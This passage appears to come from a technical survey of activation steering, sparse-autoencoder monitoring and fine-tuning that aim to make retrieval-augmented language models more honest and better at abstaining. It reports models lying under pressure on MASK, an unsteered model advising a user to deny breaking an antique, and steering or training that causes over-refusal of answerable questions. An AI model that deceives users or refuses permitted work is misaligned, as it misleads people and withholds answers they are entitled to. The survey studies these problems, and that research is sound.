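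|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 69.5 | 89.2 | 62.0 | 39.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 71.2 | 97.6 | 69.5 | 39.3 |
| Few-shot prompting | 67.4 | 98.4 | 66.4 | 41.4 |
| ITI | 79.8 | 86.4 | 69.0 | 41.1 |
| LITO | 84.6 | 62.3 | 52.6 | 40.4 |
| QRAE | 89.6 | 95.0 | 85.1 | 63.3 |

ITI and fine-tuning have nearly the same joint score. ITI gives fewer untruthful replies (20%, compared with 29% for fine-tuning), but the fine-tuned model gives more informative replies. ITI is the better of the two when false answers would do serious harm. LITO has the second-lowest rate of false replies but a lower joint score than the unchanged model, because more than a third of its replies are uninformative.

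QRAE has the best score in every column except informativeness. Most of the gain comes from the fitted vector, since using that alone gave a joint score of 83.3, against 74.2 for choosing the heads alone. Training on TruthfulQA raised MC1 by 24.2 points on TruthfulQA itself, but only 5.2 on Natural Questions and 3.7 on TriviaQA, so much of what QRAE learns is specific to TruthfulQA. QRAE also makes steering harder to compare with fine-tuning, because it leaves the language model's weights unchanged but trains two other networks on hundreds of labelled questions to control it.

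### Steering for honesty under pressure

All these tests measure whether answers are correct, so a steered model that switches from "Keller" to "Osei" may have become more accurate rather than more honest. MASK can be used to distinguish the two because it compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral prompts.

Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, used MASK to test seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They derived their steering vector from pairs of prompts they wrote, one meant to bring out honest behaviour and the other dishonest behaviour, rather than from true and false answers. For each pair, they recorded the difference in activations at the last token. They then took, for each layer, the direction along which these differences varied most.

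They then spread the push over many layers, with a strength that follows a bell curve:

α(layer) = exp(−(layer − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here μ is the layer where the push is strongest and σ sets the width of the curve. If μ is 16 and σ is 4, layer 16 gets the full push, layers 12 and 20 get 61% of it, and layers 8 and 24 get 14%. The researchers compared this method with steering a single layer.

| MASK honesty score | Unsteered | Single layer | Bell curve |
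|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

Distributing the steering across layers in a bell curve beat both alternatives on six of the seven models, all except Mistral. The largest gain over no steering was on Llama-3.1-8B, from 20.8 to 38.0. On two models, the researchers kept the total steering strength the same and varied only its distribution. The bell curve beat a random spread, an even spread over all layers and an even spread over a band of layers. It also scored higher than light fine-tuning of the same two models toward the same honest and dishonest targets.

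The scores are probably somewhat optimistic because Góral and colleagues chose their settings on a quarter of MASK and then reported results on the whole benchmark, including that quarter. They also relied on one language model to judge the replies. Even the best score in the study is far below half of the maximum.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) is a stronger test in one respect, because it built its honesty vectors for other scenarios and used MASK to check whether they carried over. On Llama-3.3-70B, three steering methods raised the share of honest answers from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest when the model was pressured about well-known facts or facts supplied in the prompt, and smaller for statistics. The result for supplied facts is encouraging for RAG, where the model must also report what its prompt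 contains. But those prompts test whether the model will misreport a fact it has accepted, and a RAG system must first decide whether to accept it.

### When the prompt contradicts the model's memory

TruthfulQA questions come without documents, so a direction learned from them separates true from false answers when the model has only its memory to draw on. Steering with that direction might also make the model rely on memory when a document is available. Bi and colleagues tested this by giving Llama-2 chat models facts that contradicted what the models had learned.

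The questions took several steps to answer. One asked about the wrestling programme WWE Velocity, and specifically for the official language of the country where its creator's spouse is a citizen. The prompt stated that the creator was Stan Lee and that the official language of the United States was German. Stan Lee's wife was a US citizen, so the expected answer was "German". The prompt also included worked examples of how to use such facts. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-chat with ten examples, next to its scores on TruthfulQA.

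| Llama-2-7B-chat | TruthfulQA MC1 | Followed the supplied facts | Followed them, one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37.6 | 81.3% | 54.5% |
| DoLa | 32.9 | 66.5% | 39.4% |
| ITI | 37.0 | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| TruthX | 54.2 | 32.7% | 22.6% |

TruthX, another steering method, trains a network to split the model's activations into one part that reflects truthfulness and another that reflects meaning, then edits the first part. It raised TruthfulQA scores and reduced use of the supplied facts, both by far more than any other method tested. In this test, ITI made the model follow the supplied facts 14 points less often without improving its TruthfulQA score.

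In the last column, the system broke each question into smaller ones and checked each answer against the supplied facts. The steered models still did much worse than the unchanged one, even though this method should make the reasoning easier to follow. Larger models also did worse when steered. With ten examples, ITI lowered the rate for Llama-2-13B-chat from 86.1% to 74.2%.

A lower rate could mean that steering had damaged the model's reasoning in general. To test whether the model was relying on its memory instead of the supplied facts, Bi and colleagues compared the probabilities of tokens that appeared only in the supplied answer or only in the remembered one. Every method they tested made the supplied answer less likely and the remembered one more likely, and with TruthX the remembered answer became the more likely of the two. Adding the facts to the prompt normally changed the model's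 activations a great deal, but it changed them less with ITI or TruthX, which also suggests that the model was relying on its memory.

This matters for RAG because a vector meant to make answers truer could strengthen the model's reliance on memory. A model that remembers Keller would then be more likely to name her even when a current page names Osei. TruthfulQA would not detect this problem.

The test's definition of success is awkward, however, because the model scored a point for following supplied facts that were false. In one reply that Bi and colleagues counted as a failure, the model said that the answer was German according to the context, then added that this was incorrect and that the official language of the US is English. That is close to the ideal reply for a user who wants to know about the world, though not for one who asked the model to reason from the stated facts. Some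 of the lost points may therefore reflect better factual judgement, and the published rates don't separate these replies from ones that ignored the prompt.

The claim about German is also much less plausible than a change of director. Steering might interfere less with a believable update than with an obvious falsehood, or it might interfere just as much because the model has no memory of the update. To find out, researchers would have to run the same comparison with outdated memories and true, current pages.

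The effect may also differ in newer models, since Llama 2 came out in 2023. Zhan and colleagues tested DoLa on Llama-3-8B with passages in which the key name had been swapped. The model gave the passage's answer 44.3% of the time with DoLa and 42.7% without it. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the large loss that DoLa caused in Llama 2 did not appear. But the test used different questions and scoring and did not include ITI or TruthX, so it is still unclear whether steering for truth weakens newer models' use of documents.

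## Steering and monitoring retrieval-augmented models

Developers can read a model's activations as well as edit them. If the activations show that a model is unsure of what it is writing, a RAG system could use them to decide when to search. *CTRLA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines reading and editing by steering a model with an honesty vector, monitoring it with a confidence vector, and searching when the confidence score drops too low.

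### Why output uncertainty can mislead

Earlier systems such as FLARE search when the model's output looks uncertain, for example when a token in the draft has a low probability. Liu and colleagues object that this assumes the output reflects the model's knowledge. A model may produce a plausible name to satisfy the user even when it has no basis for one. The trigger then measures the model's confidence in its wording, which may be a poor guide to its knowledge.

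They also argue that uncertainty in the output differs from a lack of confidence. A model that replies "I don't know" every time someone asks who heads the institute needs a search, but it looks certain because its output hardly varies. Another model that knows Osei heads the institute doesn't need a search, but it can look uncertain because it spreads probability over several ways to begin its answer, such as "Paul Osei", "The head is" or "Since Keller left".

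Paraphrases are a problem for only some measures. A system that groups answers by meaning would treat all three openings as the same answer, much as Zhou and colleagues did when they matched names across 16 samples. Refusals are a harder problem for measures of agreement, because the refusals do agree with each other. But a program can find most of them by searching for phrases such as "I don't know", and CtrlA needed such a program too.

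### Two vectors from role-play

To find the honesty vector, Liu and colleagues instructed the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, then gave it a statement. They repeated this with "dishonest" in place of "honest". Without having the model generate any text, they recorded its activations at each token of the statement and subtracted the "dishonest" activations from the "honest" ones. Because the statement was the same both times, the difference mostly reflects the instruction.

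They repeated this with 1,024 text samples made from simple scientific statements. For each layer, they used the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which the differences vary most, as the honesty vector. Góral and colleagues built their honesty vectors in a similar way, whereas ITI needs answers labelled true or false.

While the model writes, CtrlA adds the honesty vector, multiplied by a strength λ of 0.3, to every token's activations in layers 5 to 18. The main experiments used Mistral-7B, an open model already trained to follow instructions.

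The confidence vector comes from the same procedure, with "confident" and "unconfident" in the instruction. Liu and colleagues found no suitable set of statements, so they had GPT-4 write ten confident and ten unconfident ones on each of 27 topics, from economics to the weather. CtrlA doesn't add this vector to the activations. It measures how far each token's activation lies along it:

confidence = scale(average over layers of r · v) − τ

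Here r is the token's activation in one layer, v is that layer's confidence vector, and r · v multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. CtrlA averages this result over layers 10 to 25 and rescales it using the scores of earlier tokens. The threshold τ was 0 in the main experiments, so a negative score marked a token as unconfident.

### From a doubtful word to a search

CtrlA checks one segment of the answer at a time, usually a sentence. It ignores common words such as "the" and "in" and any word that already appears in the question or earlier in the answer. If any remaining token has a negative score, the system searches.

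Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a biography of the solar physicist Eugene Parker. Suppose the model's first draft is "Eugene Parker was born in Chicago." Only "born" and "Chicago" are considered, because his name is in the request and "was" and "in" are common words. If "born" scores 0.5 and "Chicago" scores −0.8, the score for "Chicago" triggers a search.

The system can form the query by deleting the doubtful word and appending the rest of the draft to the request, which gives roughly "Introduce Eugene Parker's biography. Eugene Parker was born in". It can also ask the model to write a query that would check the draft, such as "Where was Eugene Parker born?" The first method suits a retriever that matches keywords, and the second generally suits one that compares vectors, which works better with a complete question.

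The retriever returns a passage that gives Parker's birthplace as Houghton, Michigan, and another that describes his career at the University of Chicago. CtrlA puts both passages in the prompt with the request and any earlier sentences. The steered model writes the segment again: "Eugene Parker was born in Houghton, Michigan," and then moves on to the next sentence.

Honesty steering makes the model refuse more often, and the confidence monitor often misses these refusals because the model refuses with high confidence. Liu and colleagues therefore added a program that triggers a search when it finds a refusal phrase. If the model refuses because the retrieved passages are irrelevant, the system rewrites the query and searches again. After a set number of failed attempts, the model writes the segment without the passages, so a justified "I don't know" may not reach the user.

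The full procedure checks a rewritten segment for refusals but doesn't apply the confidence trigger to it again. If the retriever found an old page naming Keller, the model could copy her name and continue to the next segment. CtrlA can catch an error only if the activations indicate low confidence or the model refuses to answer.

### Where the gain comes from

Liu and colleagues tested CtrlA on 1,399 questions from PopQA about obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month. They also used ASQA, whose ambiguous questions need long answers covering several possibilities, and 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining facts. The table shows the effect of honesty steering separately from that of the rest of the system. "Honesty prompt" means that the researchers replaced steering with an instruction to be honest.

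| Mistral-7B | PopQA accuracy | ASQA, correct answers included | ASQA, fluency (MAUVE) | 2WikiMultihopQA, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single retrieval | 51.9 | 32.4 | 54.7 | not given |
| CtrlA without honesty steering | 58.5 | 36.8 | 76.5 | 34.9 |
| CtrlA with honesty prompt | 60.2 | 36.8 | 71.5 | 34.3 |
| CtrlA with honesty steering | 61.8 | 37.0 | 79.2 | 36.9 |

On PopQA, CtrlA scored 9.9 points higher than a system that searched once before answering. Without honesty steering, it still scored 6.6 points higher. Steering added the other 3.3 points, while the prompt alone added about half as much. Steering therefore beat the prompt by 1.6 points, or about 22 questions.

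On ASQA, steering barely changed the share of correct answers that the model's text included. It had a larger effect on MAUVE, which compares the text with human writing and doesn't measure truth. On 2WikiMultihopQA, steering raised exact matches by 2 points, while the honesty prompt lowered them slightly.

At this strength, steering didn't lower the scores of a model that was using retrieved passages. But the researchers didn't choose passages that contradicted the model's memory, so the test doesn't rule out Bi and colleagues' finding that steering for truth can make a model ignore its documents.

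Other parts of the system mattered more than steering. When Liu and colleagues limited the search to a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, removing the refusal program lowered PopQA accuracy from 44.1% to 38.0%. Replacing the vector-based retriever with a keyword retriever, while keeping the same kind of query, also lowered it, to 37.7%. With web results added, CtrlA reached the 61.8% in the table. Giving FLARE the same refusal program would help show how much of CtrlA's advantage comes from reading activations.

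Steering also interacts with the refusal program, because it makes the model refuse more and each refusal triggers a search that may find the answer. Some of the 3.3-point gain could therefore come from extra searches rather than from the model using its knowledge more honestly. A comparison that held the number of searches constant would separate the two effects.

The trigger may not be very selective. On TriviaQA, the search frequency stayed between about 80% and 100% across the tested thresholds, and accuracy changed by only about 2 points. The rescaling may contribute to this. If it centres the scores on their own average, some tokens will fall below zero in almost any answer, however confident the model is overall.

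CtrlA beat other adaptive systems when they used the same model. With Llama-2-7B-chat, it got 34.3% exact matches on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 30.2% for SeaKR, which estimates uncertainty from the model's internal states, 22.0% for DRAGIN, which uses the entropy of the output, and 14.3% for FLARE. CtrlA's small lead over SeaKR suggests that much of the benefit of reading activations doesn't depend on a vector derived from role-play.

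Liu and colleagues write that CtrlA searched less often than the other systems on questions that combine facts, but their figures only partly support this. On 2WikiMultihopQA, CtrlA averaged 2.01 searches, fewer than DRAGIN (2.84) but more than FLARE (0.94). On HotpotQA, it searched more often than DRAGIN (3.28 vs. 3.02). The paper also reports two accuracies for CtrlA on TriviaQA, 76.4% in the main results and 70.8% for the full system in the test of the refusal program, though it describes both as using only the 2018 Wikipedia. FLARE scored 72.4%, between the two, so it is unclear which system did better.

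Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote in the preprint of *CTRLA* that stronger honesty steering consistently improved performance on TruthfulQA. The published version instead reports that performance rose at first and then fell quickly, as it does with ITI, though the main result tables are the same in both versions. The choice of layers also matters. Without retrieval, 45 combinations of steered layers gave accuracies of roughly 50% to 55% on TriviaQA, while the unsteered model scored 53.8%.

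CtrlA's best-known comparison is with Self-RAG, a model fine-tuned to decide when to search. CtrlA scored 61.8% on PopQA and the 7-billion-parameter Self-RAG scored 54.9%, but CtrlA used Mistral and Self-RAG used Llama 2. With ordinary single retrieval, Mistral scored 51.9% and Llama 2 scored 38.2%, so the gap between the base models was about twice as large as CtrlA's lead. Self-RAG improved on its base model's single-retrieval score by 16.7 points, compared with 9.9 points for CtrlA.

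That doesn't show that fine-tuning works better either. The base version of Llama 2 had not been trained to follow instructions, so it had more room to improve. The two systems also searched different copies of Wikipedia and collected different text from the web. The comparison can't separate the effects of steering and fine-tuning from the effects of using different models and documents.

None of these scores measures honesty directly. On PopQA, admitting ignorance and giving a wrong answer both count as failures, so accuracy can't show whether CtrlA made the model more honest.

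### Honesty or a manner of speaking

The instruction to "pretend" raises a doubt about what the vectors represent. An actor playing a dishonest person changes their manner as well as their statements, so the difference between the two roles could include moral attitude, politeness or caution, not only honesty.

Some examples in the published paper support a link with honesty. When asked where Doc Parker was born and given passages that didn't say, the unsteered model answered Chicago, while the steered model replied that the information didn't state his birthplace. Góral and colleagues also found that vectors from honest and dishonest prompts raised scores on MASK.

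Another example suggests that steering affects more than honesty. A user asks how to avoid being caught after breaking an antique. The unsteered model suggests denying any knowledge of it, while the steered model suggests repairing it or donating to an organisation that preserves such objects. The second answer is more ethical, but the model isn't reporting its own knowledge in either reply, so the change isn't evidence that it has become more honest in the sense that matters for RAG.

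The confidence vector is more clearly connected with tone. Without steering, the model named Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin when asked about the first Moon landing. When Liu and colleagues used the vector to make the model less confident, it answered "I don't know", followed by a string of "um" and "maybe". The change in tone also kept the model from giving an answer it could recall.

The monitor also responds to the tone of the retrieved context. In one test, passages contained the false claim that purple lies between blue and yellow on the colour spectrum. Some versions presented it as speculative and others as well established, and the confidence scores varied with the wording. The monitor also gave low scores to hedging words such as "possible" and "may", and reacted to a scene in which someone attends a party without knowing anyone.

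Sensitivity to tone can be useful, because a claim presented as uncertain deserves less trust and a hedged answer may well mean the model needs to search. But an outdated page about the institute is likely to name Keller without qualification. A monitor that responds to assertive tone would give her name a high score, and could give a lower score to a cautious but current report of Osei's appointment.

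Liu and colleagues tested the monitor on 100 questions, and it classified 89 correctly (47 of 50 answerable questions and 42 of 50 unanswerable ones). However, GPT-4 wrote the answerable questions to be easy enough for a nursery-school child, such as how many days there are in a week. The unanswerable ones came from a dataset of questions that are philosophical, subjective or without scientific consensus, such as whether dogs name their owners.

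These two groups of questions differ in style and subject as well as in whether they have an answer. The dataset also contains ordinary factual questions, but the researchers left them out because they couldn't predict which ones the model would know. A retrieval trigger has to work on those factual questions, because a search can help with an obscure person's birthplace but not with whether we are really alive. A more useful test would take factual questions, record whether the model answers each one correctly without documents, and check whether low confidence scores predict the errors.

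### Splitting activations into features

A vector built from two roles can mix several properties because the roles differ in several ways. Researchers can look for narrower signals with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small neural network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Each feature is a direction in the activations, and researchers hope it corresponds to a single idea, such as a date or a refusal.

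An SAE has two steps. The encoder turns the activation x into a longer list of feature values, and the decoder uses that list to rebuild the activation:

z = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The function σ sets most of the values in z to zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ so that the rebuilt activation x̂ stays close to x. In Llama-3.1-8B, an activation has 4,096 numbers, so an SAE that expands it eightfold has 32,768 features. To rebuild the activation, the decoder multiplies each active feature's value by that feature's direction and adds the results.

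Training an SAE requires a large amount of ordinary text but no labels for truth or honesty. Researchers need labels afterwards, to find which features are active when a model makes a particular mistake. They can then monitor those features to detect the mistake, or add the features' directions to the model's activations to steer it.

### Detecting unsupported answers

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) uses SAE features to detect statements that the retrieved context doesn't support. Its detector, RAGLens, runs a model over the question, the passages and a finished answer. For each feature, it keeps the highest value across the answer's tokens, since one invented date is enough to make an answer unfaithful.

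The researchers ranked the features by how much each one revealed about whether human annotators had marked an answer as a hallucination, and kept the top 1,000. They then fitted a model that adds up a separate contribution from each:

log-odds of hallucination = b + f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f₁₀₀₀(z₁₀₀₀)

Each f is a curve showing how the risk changes as that feature gets stronger. Because the contributions are added together, a developer can see which features led to a warning and which words activated them. One feature in Llama-3.1-8B responds to unsupported numbers and times, such as "at the age of 34" when the passage gives no age. Another responds more strongly to words that the passage supports, and it lowers the estimated risk.

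Xiong and colleagues compared RAGLens with other detectors on answers from two Llama 2 models. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a detector assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen hallucinated answer than to a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing would score 0.5. ITI is used here as a probe-based detector, and ReDeEP is an earlier detector that also uses the model's internal workings.

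| Detector | RAGTruth, 7B | Dolly, 7B | RAGTruth, 13B | Dolly, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.709 | 0.619 | 0.850 | 0.642 |
| ITI | 0.671 | 0.549 | 0.850 | 0.653 |
| ReDeEP | 0.746 | 0.795 | 0.824 | 0.842 |
| RAGLens | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.896 | 0.857 |

RAGLens came first in all four tests, although its lead over ReDeEP was small on Dolly with the larger model. It still made many mistakes. Its balanced accuracy, which weights hallucinated and faithful answers equally, was 76% on RAGTruth answers from the 7-billion-parameter model.

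RAGLens also did better than asking each model to reason about whether an answer was faithful. Xiong and colleagues conclude that models "know more than they tell", an idea Li and colleagues also used to explain ITI. As with ITI's probes, RAGLens had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from labelled examples, while the model had only a prompt.

How well a detector worked on new data depended on its training set. A detector trained on RAGTruth, which includes summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of data, scored 0.802 on AggreFact, a set of summaries. One trained on AggreFact scored 0.533 on RAGTruth, barely better than chance, and 0.467 with the larger Llama 2 model. A developer therefore can't assume that a detector built for one kind of document will work on another.

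The SAE may not add much accuracy. When the researchers replaced its features with the raw activations and kept enough values, the detector did about as well. The SAE did better when they kept only a few values, because it concentrated the useful information in fewer features. That makes the detector easier to inspect, but it doesn't show that the SAE finds information that ordinary probes miss.

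Xiong and colleagues also used RAGLens's warnings to improve answers. They ran the detector on 450 answers from the smaller Llama 2 model, then asked the model to revise them. Some prompts contained only the detector's verdict, while others also pointed out the suspicious words. Two people checked 45 of the answers and found hallucinations in 32 of the originals, 28 of the revisions made after the simple warning, and 25 of those made after the more detailed one.

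Improvements measured by language-model judges were smaller on the full set. With GPT-4o as the judge, the hallucination rate fell from 37.8% to 34.2% after detailed feedback. With OpenAI's o3, it fell from 64.4% to 58.9%. The judges' estimates of the original rate differed by far more than the feedback changed it, though the rate fell with every judge. These rates also don't show whether the revisions removed useful, supported information along with the errors.

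Xiong and colleagues directly steered a feature that is active just before the model invents an unsupported number. When they set it to zero or below after the words "at the age of", the model still invented an age. When they raised it to 20, the model instead wrote "an unspecified age". They suggest that the feature reflects the model's awareness that a detail may be unsupported. If so, the feature is a warning that normally doesn't prevent the error, and strengthening it makes the warning more effective.

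This evidence comes from a few examples, but it shows why we can't simply turn a good detector into a steering method by suppressing whatever predicts an error. Timing is another problem, because a feature linked to wrong opening hours in Llama-2-13B usually became active only when the model was already writing the error. Xiong and colleagues therefore revised finished answers instead of steering the model.

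### Switching between answering and refusing

In *Sparse Latents Steer Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used SAE features to control whether Llama-3.1-8B answered a question or replied "Unknown", and whether it followed the retrieved context or its parametric knowledge. They paired questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with either a passage that contained the answer or an irrelevant one. They prompted the model to reply "Unknown" if the passage held no relevant information.

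They then compared how often each feature was active at the last token of the prompt, just before the model replied:

separation = share of refusals with the feature active − share of answers with it active

A feature that was active in 70% of refusals and 20% of answers would score 0.5. The researchers used the same calculation to find features that separated replies based on the passage from those based on memory. The strongest features were most common in the middle layers.

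The researchers steered the model by adding the direction of one feature at a time to its activations. They tested each intended change on 300 questions. The best features turned refusals into answers, and answers from memory into answers from the passage, almost every time. Others turned answers into refusals in more than 90% of cases. Getting the model to answer from memory instead of the passage was harder. Randomly chosen features had much less effect, so disturbing the model alone doesn't explain the result.

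When the researchers wanted the model to answer from the passage, they counted a reply as a success if enough of its words matched the text, so a high success rate here doesn't mean that the replies were true. One test question is what kind of movement an electron lacks in its ground state. The answer is angular momentum, but an irrelevant passage mentions a "helical trajectory". If steering changed the reply from "Unknown" to "helical trajectory", that would count as a success, even though the model had replaced an honest refusal with a false answer.

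The test of moving the model from the passage to its memory was closer to a test of factuality. Xin and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly without a passage but incorrectly with an irrelevant one, and they counted steering as successful only if it restored the correct answer. Such errors are the kind of over-reliance on irrelevant text that Zhou and colleagues found. The shift from passage to memory was also the hardest change to produce by steering.

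Xin and colleagues then checked whether the refusal features controlled the decision to refuse or just the word "Unknown". They changed the prompt so that the model had to reply "NULL" instead when it lacked information. Features from layers up to 19 generally still produced the correct refusal, but those from later layers almost never did. Some of the later features made the model write "Unknown" anyway, and one made it repeat the word many times.

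The later features had passed the original test because "Unknown" was both the decision and the word that expressed it, and changing the word separated the two. A similar test could show whether CtrlA's confidence score tracks a model's knowledge or its tone. Researchers could keep the model's knowledge the same, make it speak firmly or hesitantly, and check whether the score changes.

The features that passed the "NULL" test are better candidates for controlling refusal. To study how they work, Xin and colleagues examined four attention heads that copy information from documents. Steering towards an answer made these heads attend more to the passage and less to the word "Unknown" in the prompt. Steering towards refusal had the opposite effect. The features also worked on the instruction-tuned version of the same model, and average success stayed at around 80% or higher with up to five documents.

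Even if steering works reliably, a system still has to decide when to use it. In the "NULL" test, the passage spelled out what the abbreviation IRC stood for, and the unsteered model answered from it. Steering then made the model refuse. The researchers counted this as a success, but a user would experience it as over-refusal. To avoid this, a system would need to judge whether the passage contained an answer before steering the model, and Joren and colleagues' sufficiency label could help it do so.

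## Training models to answer or abstain

Fine-tuning can build the choice between answering and refusing into a model's weights. The developer needs a target reply for each training question, and the best target depends on what the model can recall. For example, "Osei" is a good target if the model can recall his appointment, but otherwise that target would train the model to give names without any basis.

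In R-tuning, an early method, the developer first tests the model on a set of questions. The developer then trains it to write the correct answer to each one, followed by "I am sure" if the model got the question right in the test, or "I am unsure" if it got it wrong. At run time, the system removes any answer that the model marks as unsure. Zhou and colleagues tested a simpler version, with "I don't know" as the target for questions the model got wrong. Self-RAG trains a model to decide when to search, and the model may search several times during one answer.

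A model can respond to each test question with a correct answer, a wrong answer or an abstention. If training reduces the number of wrong answers, the combined number of correct answers and abstentions must rise by the same amount. Users who need an answer will care which of the two increased.

### Learning from labelled examples

In *ConfRAG*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a training method called ConfQA. They wrote 3,000 simple questions from DBpedia, a database of facts about subjects such as people, films and places, split equally among well-known, less known and obscure subjects. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B answered each question, and a larger Llama model compared its answer with the database. The training target was the correct answer if the model had answered correctly, and "I am unsure about the answer" if it had not. The researchers also told the model to "answer only if you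 are confident", during training and afterwards.

They then tested the model without retrieval on new DBpedia questions and three other sets: IMDb questions about films, SimpleQA's short factual questions, and CRAG, which mixes simple questions with ones that need reasoning. The figures are percentages of all questions, before and after training.

| Questions | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
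| DBpedia | 52.0 → 31.5 | 22.0 → 63.3 | 26.0 → 5.2 |
| IMDb | 44.8 → 32.5 | 34.2 → 63.3 | 21.0 → 4.2 |
| SimpleQA | 20.0 → 4.9 | 44.1 → 93.1 | 35.9 → 2.1 |
| CRAG | 58.7 → 39.4 | 15.6 → 56.2 | 25.7 → 4.4 |

Huang and colleagues claim that hallucination fell from 20–40% to below 5%, which is accurate except on DBpedia, where the rate ended slightly above 5%. The whole reduction came from abstentions, and correct answers also fell on every dataset. On DBpedia, wrong answers fell by 20.8 points and correct answers by 20.5, so the three-way score (correct minus wrong) barely changed, from 26.0 to 26.3. The score rose most on SimpleQA, from −15.8 to 2.8, because the model attempted only 7% of the questions. It got three in ten of those wrong.

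The model learned something about which questions to decline. The share of its answers that were wrong fell from 33% to 14% on DBpedia and from 30% to 10% on CRAG, whereas refusing more questions at random would have left that share unchanged. The model also abstained most on obscure subjects, where its knowledge was weakest. Whether this is worth the lost answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, the DBpedia score rises from −26 to 16.

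The low error rates depend on the instruction as well as the training. Without training, the instruction lowered Llama's correct answers on DBpedia by 5 points and did not reduce its wrong ones. When the trained model ran without the instruction, it got 26.8% of SimpleQA questions wrong instead of 2.1%, and 23.4% of CRAG questions instead of 4.4%, but it kept nearly all of its correct answers. Training therefore taught the model to act on the instruction, and a developer can leave the instruction out where a wrong guess does little harm.

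The choice of training targets mattered even more. In one comparison, Huang and colleagues used the correct answer as the target for every question, including those the model had got wrong. On DBpedia, this version abstained on 2.8% of questions, while the untrained model with the same instruction abstained on 26.8%. The model had learned to guess on questions it used to decline, which raised correct answers by one percentage point and wrong answers by 23 points, to 49.2%. When the training questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions that mixes facts with reasoning, the model instead abstained on 92.7% of CRAG questions.

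ConfQA did little damage to other abilities. Without the instruction, the trained model scored 82.8% on MMLU, compared with 82.7% before training. In biographies, the share of claims supported by evidence rose from 35% to 42%, though the model declined to write biographies for 13% of the people.

### Using "I am unsure" to trigger a search

Abstaining is less of a problem for the user if the system can then look up the answer. Huang and colleagues built a retrieval system, ConfRAG, on this idea. They first tested whether an ordinary model's confidence estimates could be used to decide when to retrieve, and found that the estimates were far too high. When Llama-3.1-70B gave a confidence of 80% on CRAG, its answers were right 33% of the time.

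ConfRAG starts the trained model and retrieval at the same time. If the model answers, the system cancels retrieval and returns the answer. If the model replies that it is unsure, the system waits for the documents, and an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B writes an answer from them. Questions about changing facts always go to retrieval, even when the model is confident. If a user asks who heads the institute, this rule would stop the system from returning a confident answer of Keller without consulting the documents, as long as the system recognises that the post can change hands.

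On SimpleQA, the full system answered 77.2% of questions correctly, compared with 4.9% for the trained model alone and 78.1% for a system that retrieved documents for every question. On CRAG, ConfRAG was slightly more accurate than constant retrieval (62.3% vs. 61.1%) and cut the median waiting time from 1.9 to 1.3 seconds. It is less clear how much retrieval ConfRAG saves, because the reduction in unnecessary searches is given as over 30% in the paper's abstract but 5–19% in its results section.

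Adding retrieval also brought back most of the wrong answers. ConfRAG answered 23.5% of CRAG questions incorrectly, close to the 25.7% for Llama without ConfQA training or documents. Only 4.4 points of this came from the trained model's own answers, and the rest came from the ordinary model that read the documents, which had not been trained when to abstain. ConfQA teaches a model when to search, but a RAG system also has to detect when the search has failed. The "over 95%" accuracy claimed for ConfRAG assumes that retrieval always produces the right answer.

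### Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones

Reinforcement learning can train the model on both decisions. Instead of copying a target reply, the model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues use the three-way score (+1, 0 or −1) as the reward and compare each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

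Suppose the model responds to the question about the institute eight times, naming Osei twice and Keller five times, and abstaining once. The average reward is −0.375, so the abstention scores above average and training makes it more likely. If the model instead names Osei five times and Keller twice, the average is 0.375 and training makes abstention less likely. The reward therefore favours abstention when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which matches the 50% threshold of the three-way score. A right-or-wrong reward gives an abstention the same −1 as a wrong answer.

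Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on CRAG, then tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives average percentages across the four sets before and after training.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no retrieval | 32.1 → 31.0 | 14.8 → 48.5 | 53.1 → 20.5 |
| Llama, with retrieval | 37.7 → 44.4 | 8.2 → 36.8 | 54.1 → 18.8 |
| Qwen, no retrieval | 22.7 → 18.6 | 15.9 → 68.5 | 61.4 → 12.9 |
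| Qwen, with retrieval | 38.6 → 37.6 | 14.9 → 47.8 | 46.5 → 14.6 |

Wrong answers fell by 32 to 49 points, while correct answers fell by 4 points at most. This is a much better trade-off than ConfQA's, although the models and question sets differ. Most of the drop in wrong answers still came from abstentions. Only Llama with retrieval gave more correct answers, which account for about a fifth of its drop in wrong answers. The right-or-wrong reward raised Llama's correct answers further, to 52.2%, but left 47.7% wrong. Practice at answering from passages therefore probably explains the extra correct answers, some of which were lost when abstaining also earned credit.

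More of the improvement came from correct answers on questions that ask the model to compare two named things, such as which is larger. These questions are easy to guess at because the prompt contains both possible answers. Llama's correct answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9%, while its abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%.

Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so with a reward of a for abstaining, answering pays when

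p > (1 + a) / 2

The results are for Llama on CRAG, with retrieval.

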